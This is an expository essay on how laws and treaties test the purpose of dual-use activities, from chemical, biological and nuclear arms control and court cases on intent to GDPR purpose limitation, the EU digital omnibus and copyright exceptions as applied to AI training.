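Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under the threat of Western military strikes. A joint OPCW-UN mission eliminated the declared stockpile in about a year. By 2014, however, there were new reports of chemical attacks, and doubts about whether Syria had declared everything.

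Governments still did not ask for a challenge inspection. Trapp suggests that they feared the political risks, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. The Executive Council had also given inspectors a broader power to visit any site in Syria that another member identified, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted, but no member used that power either. Instead, the Director-General set up two investigative teams with the Syrian government's consent. What the teams could do depended on what Syria, and later Russia, was willing to support.

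President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors could then compare Syria's declaration with what was there. They concluded that the old government had deliberately left out many important parts of the programme. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In March, according to the OPCW, 19 of the 26 problems it had identified in Syria's declarations remained open, and more than 100 locations might have been involved. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) describes the bombs as part of the undeclared arsenal, and Al-Monitor's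 *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that this was the first such destruction since 2014.

Syria's deception is weak evidence against the purpose test. Inspectors would have recognised the purpose of a bomb designed to spread a toxic chemical if they had found one, but they lacked access and information. Inspectors enforcing a purely act-based rule, such as a ban on owning more than a kilogram of sarin, would have missed the same hidden stocks.

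### Tear gas and opioids

The test of types and quantities works poorly for tear gas. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The type and number of grenades can be the same in both cases, so checking them reveals little about their purpose. Members must declare which riot-control chemicals they hold, but they need not accept regular inspections of them. In November 2025, the Director-General told members that this made it impossible to verify that the chemicals were only for riot control.

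Location can be better evidence of purpose. Three OPCW reports, the first in November 2024 and the last in June 2025, confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line, where no one would be using it for riot control. But the reports did not establish who had used the chemicals, because Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying them.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention narrowed one permitted purpose, law enforcement, by excluding a specific act from it. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members decided that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as the treaty permits it, so a police force that does so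 can no longer defend itself by explaining its motives.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an older version of the same test. Article I bans biological agents and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies their type and quantity. The treaty has no inspectorate and requires no regular declarations, although members have agreed to exchange some information each year. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets.

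The first of these arguments had some force, because quantity is worse evidence in biology than in chemistry. Bacteria reproduce. One gram becomes a tonne after about 20 doublings, since

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

A stock that doubles every half hour would grow about a million-fold in ten hours, given ideal conditions and enough fermenters. Real production is slower, but a small stock today is still poor evidence of how large the stock will be in a month.

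The Soviet Union took advantage of this ambiguity. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, yet in the early 1970s it began a large expansion of its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also developed real vaccines and medicines. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the plant could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days. The plant was a reserve for wartime, so an inspector checking quantities in peacetime might have found very little.

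An accident and a defector did more than the treaty to expose the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the work. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the research was for vaccines and defence, but the visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, which fitted a weapons programme better. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

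The lack of an inspectorate can also hurt a government that is telling the truth. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on public health. The treaty's members held a special meeting but could not agree on a conclusion. The UN Security Council then voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Most governments did not believe the accusation, but no standing body existed whose inspection records could have refuted it.

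### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Negotiators of the nuclear treaties found a workable test of purpose for nuclear materials but not for nuclear explosions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons may run reactors, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors try to account for the material closely. If someone diverts any, the amount on hand should no longer match the records.

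The treaty also allowed for peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers then seriously proposed to dig harbours and canals with nuclear devices. The United States carried out 27 explosions to research such uses between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120, including one that created a reservoir and several that put out burning gas wells. Article V promised members without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits, with the nuclear powers supplying the explosions. But those members could not build "nuclear explosive devices" of their own for any purpose, because the negotiators saw that a country with a device for digging harbours would also have a bomb.

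India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes, and India maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said that the test had been a bomb and was "not all that peaceful".

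Inspecting the device could not have settled the argument, because a bomb and an excavation device use the same kind of material in similar amounts. An explosion in the desert also shows the designers that their design works, whatever they mean to do with it next. Making ink from thiodiglycol uses up the chemical, but a peaceful nuclear explosion leaves the country knowing how to make a nuclear weapon.

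The United States and the Soviet Union tried an intermediate solution, classifying nuclear explosions by location instead of purpose. Every explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and explosions elsewhere counted as peaceful. A 1974 treaty limited their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1976 treaty set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. Because the limits were the same, neither side could test a larger weapon by calling the test peaceful.

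The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the distinction between weapon tests and peaceful explosions, and forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, but settled for a clause that lets a future review conference consider one. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and then propose an amendment that rules out any military benefit. Because the ban covers every nuclear explosion, verifying it does not require finding out what an explosion was for. A worldwide network of stations monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive traces.

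The act-based ban is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States, China and India, had not done so when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Compliance is also hard to verify when explosions are very small. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests with a very small nuclear yield, which Russia denied. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might help with such disputes, but they cannot begin until it takes effect.

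### From tonnes to files

The purpose of an activity was easiest to check where permitted work used up a material that could be measured, where weapons work left a different trace, and where outsiders had a right to inspect.

| | What outsiders can measure | What distinguishes forbidden work | Who has a right to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Tonnes bought, used and sold | Unexplained surpluses, unsuitable types | Inspectors, at declared sites or after a challenge |
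| Biological agents | Stocks, which can grow quickly, and equipment | Scale, equipment for aerosols, secrecy | No standing inspectorate |
| Nuclear material | Kilograms | Gaps in the accounts | Inspectors, at declared sites and sometimes elsewhere |
| Nuclear explosions | Shock waves and radioactive traces | Nothing reliable | Anyone with suitable instruments, from a distance |

The test of quantity mostly doesn't work for data and software. If an employee of the vaccine company that uploaded genomes of dangerous viruses copies them for a weapons programme, the company still has every file, so there is no shortfall like the missing 15 tonnes. The amount of data is also a poor guide to the danger. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters, so as plain text it takes up less space than a typical phone photo. Model weights are much larger, but one copy can serve any number of purposes.

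The test of types transfers better to AI. An online retailer has no obvious use for data on how mutations help a virus to spread, just as a police force has none for nerve gas. A government could list data sets and specialised models with few peaceful uses, as Schedule 1 lists nerve agents. The list would be short, though, because peaceful and harmful work often need the same information. A drug company, for example, wants to predict which molecules are toxic so that it can avoid them. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, finds that tools that make such predictions could help the organisation anticipate new chemical threats, but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals.

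Inspection depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a model for its customers can keep logs, and an auditor could compare these with a customer's declared purpose, much as an inspector compares an ink maker's purchases with its sales. If the customer downloads the weights and runs them privately, the developer has no such logs. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, as they can with chemicals, but the count does not show what the chips are calculating. A general-purpose model also resembles the reserve plant at Stepnogorsk, because it can do harmless work until someone wants to use it for harm, and it can then switch without being rebuilt.

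AI may also make the chemical treaty harder to enforce. The same OPCW report warns that remotely controlled automated laboratories could change the traditional signs of weapons activity because they need fewer skilled people on site. Inspectors there may find an honest operator who knows little about what its customers want. The report recommends developing indicators of misuse and sharing them with governments.

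Governments could also forbid some AI activities whatever their purpose, as the test ban does for nuclear explosions. The test ban prevented relatively little useful work, because by 1996 both superpowers had stopped using nuclear explosions for engineering and few people missed them. A similar ban on answering questions about viruses would prevent much more useful work by virologists, doctors and students.

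## How do courts decide what something was for?

Courts have more practice than weapons inspectors at working out what someone intended, because many crimes depend on intention. Without a confession, prosecutors often rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a court can infer another fact. A man who carries a ladder past a warehouse at three in the morning may have an innocent reason, but if he also has the guards' rota in his pocket, a jury will probably infer that he planned to break in.

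Under some laws, courts apply an objective test instead of asking what the defendant was thinking. They may ask, for example, whether the defendant's conduct makes sense for the claimed purpose. In practice, such a test often shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant, because the person who chose the conduct is usually best placed to explain it.

### Counting whales

The whaling convention of 1946 lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales. In November 2005 Japan launched a larger programme, JARPA II. Japan sold the meat, as the treaty allows.

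In May 2010, Australia sued Japan over JARPA II, a whaling programme in the Antarctic. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice considered whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, which included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling competition among whale species. The court declined to judge the merit of the science or the motives of individual officials. An official could hope to keep the whaling industry alive, as long as the research alone justified the number of whales killed.

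| Species | Target per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 10 in the first season, then between 0 and 3 a year |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

Japan's case was weakened because its whalers killed fewer whales than planned. Japan had justified its target of 850 by its research aims. When the catch fell far short, it changed neither the aims nor the target, and said the smaller catch could still produce meaningful results. If so, it is hard to see why the programme had needed 850. The targets for fin and humpback whales, by contrast, were too small by Japan's own calculations to provide the information it wanted. The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on methods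 such as biopsies and satellite tags.

Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after its whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Neither paper related to the programme's aims, and both used data from whales caught during a feasibility study.

The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, although JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called research. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Although Australia had brought the claim, gaps in the evidence counted against Japan, because the court concluded that the evidence did not establish that the programme was reasonable. Judge Owada dissented from both the court's method and its result.

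Much of this evidence existed because the treaty requires a government to submit its research plans to the Commission's scientific committee before it issues permits. The court found that Japan had done so, and the judges could compare the number in its plan with the actual catch.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then drew up a new research plan with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and its whalers caught that number in 2015–16. It also excluded disputes about living resources at sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 Japan left the Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment stopped one programme, but Japan also learned from it how to design a plan that would be harder to challenge.

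### Germs and glass pipes

US law applies a similar test to people who possess dangerous biological agents or toxins. Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), contains two possession offences. Anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life, and the prosecution has to prove that intended use. The other offence carries up to ten years and covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or quantity that research, protection or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this second offence, which the USA PATRIOT Act amended, as the broader of the two.

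Under the second offence, a jury applies the treaties' "types and quantities" test. A hospital laboratory that keeps a few vials of a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests has an obvious justification, while a man with the same vials in his garage probably has none. The prosecution still has to prove that there was no justification, but an owner who offers no explanation risks conviction.

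An unusual explanation can make an owner's purpose harder to judge. In 2004 police officers saw laboratory equipment at the home of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions. Federal investigators seized his materials, and their subpoenas cited section 175, the federal biological weapons law. Prosecutors charged him only with mail and wire fraud, over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

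Courts have more experience with a law on drug paraphernalia, which covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd., et al. v. United States* (1994), officers had searched a businesswoman's home and premises and seized pipes, scales, substances for diluting drugs, and advertisements for her products. She and her company argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's state of mind. The US Supreme Court held instead that the definition sets an objective standard, based on how customers are likely to use the item, and it upheld the convictions. The prosecution still had to prove that the seller knew about the likely use.

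The statute lists evidence for courts to consider, including instructions, advertising, how a shop displays the item, and whether the item has legitimate uses. This evidence helps courts classify items that also have innocent uses. In *United States v. Search of Music City Marketing*, the trial court acknowledged that scales have many uses but noted that the company had stored its scales among other drug paraphernalia. The court also noted that the company had offered no credible evidence that people used its snuff dispensers mainly for anything but drugs.

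The journalist Jacob Sullum doubts that such a test is objective. In *Tainted by drugs*, he describes a raid on the company of the comedian Tommy Chong, who said his glass pipes were art. Sullum argues that what matters in practice is the judgment of a prosecutor who does not believe the sign saying "For Tobacco Use Only". A seller of drug pipes can put up that declaration of purpose as easily as a tobacconist can, so it would be strange if a court had to believe it. But Sullum is right that a list of factors without fixed weights leaves prosecutors a lot of discretion, and a shopkeeper may not know whether a pipe is legal to sell until someone brings charges.

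### A search for $5,000

Concern that people could not tell whether they were breaking the law also helps explain why the Supreme Court kept purpose out of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation or who "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase means using authorised access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain".

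Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence plate database that his department allowed him to search only for police work. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, supposedly to check whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

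In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that Van Buren's purpose did not matter under this clause, although nobody disputed that the search was improper.

Justice Barrett's majority opinion depends heavily on the word "so". She read it as referring to the method the statute had just mentioned, using a computer that one may access. On this reading, an employee commits the offence by getting into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason. The government read "so" as covering any explicit limit on the circumstances of access, including limits in a workplace policy, but Barrett found nothing in the text to support this.

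She also looked at the rest of the statute. The ban on access without authorisation depends only on whether a person may enter the computer, a test she called "gates-up-or-down". She saw no reason for Congress to apply that test to the computer but make access to the files inside it depend on motive. The statute also lets victims sue for damage and loss, but it defines both mainly as technical harm, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search had harmed no files.

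The majority also worried about the consequences of the government's interpretation. Employers often say that staff may use computers only for business, so an employee who read the news at work might commit a federal crime. Liability could also depend on how a policy was worded. If one police department forbade officers to search a database for private reasons and another forbade them to use the results for private reasons, the same search could be a crime in the first department but not in the second.

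Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, he argued that Van Buren had no right to use his access to obtain the information for an improper purpose. Thomas thought whether someone is "entitled" to a thing depends on the circumstances. For example, a valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Thomas also thought any ordinary speaker would say Van Buren had exceeded his authorised access. The majority admitted that this might have been a good point if the statute had not defined the phrase.

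The majority's test is much easier to apply, since a system administrator can usually say whether an account was allowed to open a file. But it misses the many insiders who misuse information they may lawfully see. An employee of the vaccine company who may open its virus genomes would not breach this clause by copying them for a weapons programme, although other laws would apply. The court also left open whether only a technical barrier can put a file off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. If a policy can, employers may be able to restore some purpose-based limits.

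### Hacking tools in Germany

Since August 2007, section 202c of Germany's criminal code has made it an offence to prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The law alarmed security researchers, who use many of the same programs as criminals. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argued that a program has no clear purpose outside the situation in which someone uses it.

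Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One ran tests for a firm that tries to break into its clients' systems at their request. Another, a Berlin professor, gave his students security tools and had heard that a few of them misused the tools. The third used Linux and feared that merely installing nmap, a network-scanning program, could be a crime.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court refused to hear the complaints because the offence did not cover the conduct the complainants had described. The judges quoted dictionaries to show that a purpose is something a person aims at, which is different from what a thing is suitable for. A program therefore falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it to commit the listed crimes. That intention must also show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal uses. The offence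 does not cover dual-use tools, even if they are very well suited to crime.

The German test depends on the developer's purpose, while the test in *Posters 'N' Things* depends on the customers' likely use. If honest developers wrote a program for security testing and thieves became its main users, the program would still be lawful under the German test but might be illegal under a law worded like the American one.

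The testing firm also downloaded real malware from dubious forums, and the court accepted that such programs could meet the definition. It still protected the firm because the offence requires someone to be preparing a crime, and a tester who has the client's consent is not. The court advised keeping thorough records of the procedure and the client's permission. A tester who passed malware on to untrustworthy people could still be guilty if he expected and accepted that some of them would use it for crime.

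The ruling did not help researchers who look for flaws without permission. Section 202a punishes anyone who gets around a security barrier to reach data without authorisation, whatever the motive. A court convicted a programmer under it in the Modern Solution case, according to heise's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) say in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the German Informatics Society, that he had found a serious flaw in a company's software and investigated it to protect customers' data. They want the offence to require intent to cause harm. An earlier government's draft reform never got beyond the justice ministry, and Rudl (2026) reported in August in *Raus aus der Grauzone* that the current coalition had not yet acted on its own promise of reform.

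A court would still have to establish that intention. Petersen and colleagues point to Belgium, which exempts hackers who mean no harm, do no more than is necessary and proportionate, and promptly report what they find. Prompt reporting is good evidence of purpose because a flaw is much less useful to a thief once the owner knows about it.

### Records, time and a court

An objective test needs a record of the activity, which may take years to build. On the day JARPA II began, a judge could have compared its plan with the previous programme, but had no catches or papers to examine. The judgment came more than eight years later, nearly four years after Australia sued, and the court could not undo the killing of whales in the meantime. It would be reckless to wait for that kind of evidence if the activity could start a pandemic.

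The prospect of a trial can still deter people, but it also deters honest ones. Petersen and colleagues report that researchers keep quiet about flaws because they fear legal fees, house searches and the seizure of their equipment. Rudl gives the example of Lilith Wittmann, who found a serious flaw in an app belonging to the CDU, a German political party. She gave the party time to fix it before the public found out, but still faced a criminal complaint. She came to little harm, but only after a police investigation.

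An objective test would suit a large training run better than a single biology question. The question may give an AI company only a few lines of text to infer a purpose from, but a training run can last for months and leave plans, logs and results, much as the whaling programme did. If a developer had to file a plan beforehand, an auditor could later check whether the computing power and data the developer used were reasonable for the stated aim.

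## What happens when data rules turn on purpose?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already makes organisations state their purpose before they collect personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Since 2018 it has covered almost everything that companies and public bodies do with such data. Article 5(1)(b) sets out a principle that lawyers call purpose limitation, which allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing that is incompatible with those purposes.

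### A retailer's customer messages

Suppose the online retailer from the chip example has kept two million messages that customers sent to its help desk. It collected them to deal with complaints and now wants to train a model on them. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models, and often want to reuse what they already have.

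The retailer has to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, and the result depends on what the model is for.

| Factor | A model that drafts replies for the same help desk | A model that predicts who is short of money, for sale to lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both are about answering customers | Almost none |
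| Context of collection | Customers expect the firm to learn from complaints, though perhaps not in this way | Customers wrote about a late parcel |
| Nature of the data | Mostly orders and addresses, but some messages mention illness or debt | The same messages, and the sensitive ones are now the most useful |
| Consequences for customers | Small, unless the model repeats their details to a stranger | Some may be refused a loan |
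| Safeguards | The firm can remove names and addresses first | Removing names does nothing for the people whom lenders will assess |

The first project probably passes and the second almost certainly fails. But the five factors have no fixed weights, and the retailer applies them itself. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) calls the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". A regulator might check the retailer's answer later, most likely because a customer complained.

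The retailer also needs a legal basis for using the data. Companies that train AI models often rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set three conditions for this basis in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November 2026. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The firm must lack a less intrusive method that would reasonably work as well. The customers' interests and rights must not outweigh the firm's. The retailer should document its reasoning on all three before it starts. If it could train an equally good model on invented messages, it cannot use the real ones on this basis.

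A retailer that fails these tests can still ask its customers for consent, or anonymise the messages so thoroughly that the GDPR no longer applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection law has a closed list of exceptions to consent and no general balancing test. If customers never agreed to training, a firm there can only get new consent, anonymise the data or give up the project. This restriction is harder on harmless projects such as the help-desk model, but it gives a firm less room to persuade itself that a harmful project is acceptable.

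### When training counts as research

The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with whatever purpose the data originally served, so a researcher can skip the test in Article 6(4). A company therefore has a reason to describe its project as research. To help separate genuine research from the rest, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April, list six signs:

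- a methodical approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

If a project shows all six, the EDPB presumes that it is research. Otherwise the organisation has to explain why it should count.

The draft applies the list to an imaginary AI start-up that studies bias in generative models. The start-up works with a university, wins a grant that requires it to publish its results, submits to ethical review and produces a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research, even if the start-up also makes money from the findings. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff are not doing research when they analyse customers' purchases and share the results with nobody.

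An outsider can check most of the six signs, such as whether an ethics board approved the plan, much like the evidence in the whaling case. But the start-up has the data long before its paper appears, and the paper will not show what else the start-up did with them. If it later wants to use research data for an ordinary product, the compatibility test applies after all.

Statistical use of data has a similar privilege. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) considers whether machine learning could qualify, since both usually reuse data collected for another reason. One obstacle is recital 162, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, under which nobody should use statistical results to support decisions about particular people. A system that recommends products to individual shoppers uses its results mainly for such decisions.

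### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package. A new Article 88c would have stated expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the law firm Noerr, welcomed this because it would reduce legal uncertainty and reliance on consent, which the firm considers barely workable. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also supported Article 88c and an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in training material.

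The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first opposed the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on their draft of 15 April 2026. But on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, renumbered 88bis, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Council decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

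According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis would let organisations develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would now prevail automatically, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Rudl describes the change more mildly in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), since Article 6 remains the legal basis and people keep their right to object. He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as a supporter.

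None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate. If Article 88bis stays in the final text, developing AI will be a legally acceptable reason for using personal data, for both the lending model and the help-desk model. The retailer might still have to show that training is compatible with the reason its customers wrote to it, because the EDPB treats compatibility and legal basis as separate questions.

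The omnibus would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The Commission's version requires research to aim at contributing to general knowledge and wellbeing, but allows a commercial interest as well. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. Some members want to state that developing AI can be research, and others want to exclude it. A broad definition would let many more AI companies skip the compatibility test. In a note to the member states, the Council's presidency proposed a definition based partly on the EDPB's six signs and wanted to make clear that research needs no additional test (Council of the EU).

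### Binding a model to its purpose

These rules concern the data that go into a model, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are more worried about what happens to the model afterwards. They imagine researchers at a university hospital who train a model to recognise depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered in order to improve treatment. If the researchers anonymise everything properly, the GDPR no longer restricts what they do with the recordings or the finished model, and they could sell the model to an insurance company. The insurer could then run it on calls to its hotline. The GDPR would protect the callers at that point, but in practice many would consent because they could lose their insurance if they refused.

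Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would limit the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. A developer who obtained an anonymised data set from elsewhere would have to find out its original purpose. Before training, developers would also have to assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developers did not intend. If this revealed a high-risk use, they would have to register the model with an authority. The authority could then forbid them to publish the weights and require them to offer access through their own servers instead.

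A common objection to purpose limitation is that data mining looks for patterns nobody expected, so researchers cannot specify a purpose in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule leaves the hospital free to do its research and only stops others from abusing the result, which should make patients more willing to take part. This reply works well for a hospital but much less well for a general-purpose model trained on web pages, which people wrote to sell shoes or complain about a landlord. If "purpose" is defined narrowly, nobody may train such a model, and a definition broad enough to permit the training also permits almost any use.

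The rule would also catch some harmless reuse. A crisis hotline might want the depression model to help it decide which calls to answer first, and someone would have to judge whether that still counts as medical care. The rule would be hard to enforce, too, because a model's weights don't show what its owner is allowed to do with them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves warn that under the EU's AI Act, providers could pretend to have a harmless purpose to avoid stricter duties. Still, the insurer can currently buy the model legally, whereas under their rule an employee who knew about the purchase would have a violation to report.

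### LAION's photographs

EU copyright law also treats research differently. The 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright holders cannot opt out. Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for mining, whatever the purpose, but copyright holders can opt out. For material on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

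The exception in Article 3 depends on both the purpose of the activity and who carries it out. To qualify, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results.

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published a data set of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. Stability AI and other companies used it to train image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke found that the data set included one of his pictures. LAION had downloaded the picture from a photo agency's website to check that it matched its description, and Kneschke sued over that copy.

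In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the German version of the research exception covered the download. The judges counted building the data set as research because others could use it to gain knowledge and because LAION released it for free. Companies' use of the data set did not change this. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, but he had not shown that any company controlled LAION or had preferential access to its results.

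Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general mining exception also applied. The agency's terms forbade automated downloads in ordinary English, but Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret such a sentence. The lower court had leaned towards the opposite view on this point but did not need to decide it. The appeal court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

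Both courts judged LAION's purpose at the moment it made the copy, so what Stability AI did later could not make that copy unlawful. The data set contains links rather than pictures, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures and needs its own copyright exception. But the company gets the work of finding, matching and describing billions of images for free. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier quote a source that describes technology companies' use of data sets from universities and non-profits as standard practice. As Wyber points out, the copyright exceptions do not define research either, so the definition in the digital omnibus could influence future cases like Kneschke's.

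### A ban on scraping faces

The EU has also tried a rule based mostly on an act. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automatic copying) of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), an EDPB draft on a related subject, distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping by how specific the collection criteria are, regardless of the tools used. The ban applies even when the motive is good, so a company that scraped everyone's face to find missing children would still break it.

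The ban still depends partly on purpose, because it covers only databases for recognising people. The European Commission's guidance excludes face collections used to train a model to generate pictures of imaginary people. The files could be the same in both cases, so a company could switch a collection from one use to the other without downloading anything new.

Legislators had companies like Clearview AI in mind. This American firm has copied tens of billions of photos from the web and sells a face search engine to police forces. European regulators had already punished it under the GDPR. Italy's regulator found, among other violations, that Clearview had broken purpose limitation, because people had put their photos online for quite different reasons. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied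 with its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. That makes

20 + 20 + 20 + 5.2 + 30.5 = €95.7 million.

There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It has also contested a British fine of £7.5 million since 2022, although an appeal tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law covers its activities. That same month, a privacy group filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which could put the managers at legal risk if they travel to Europe.

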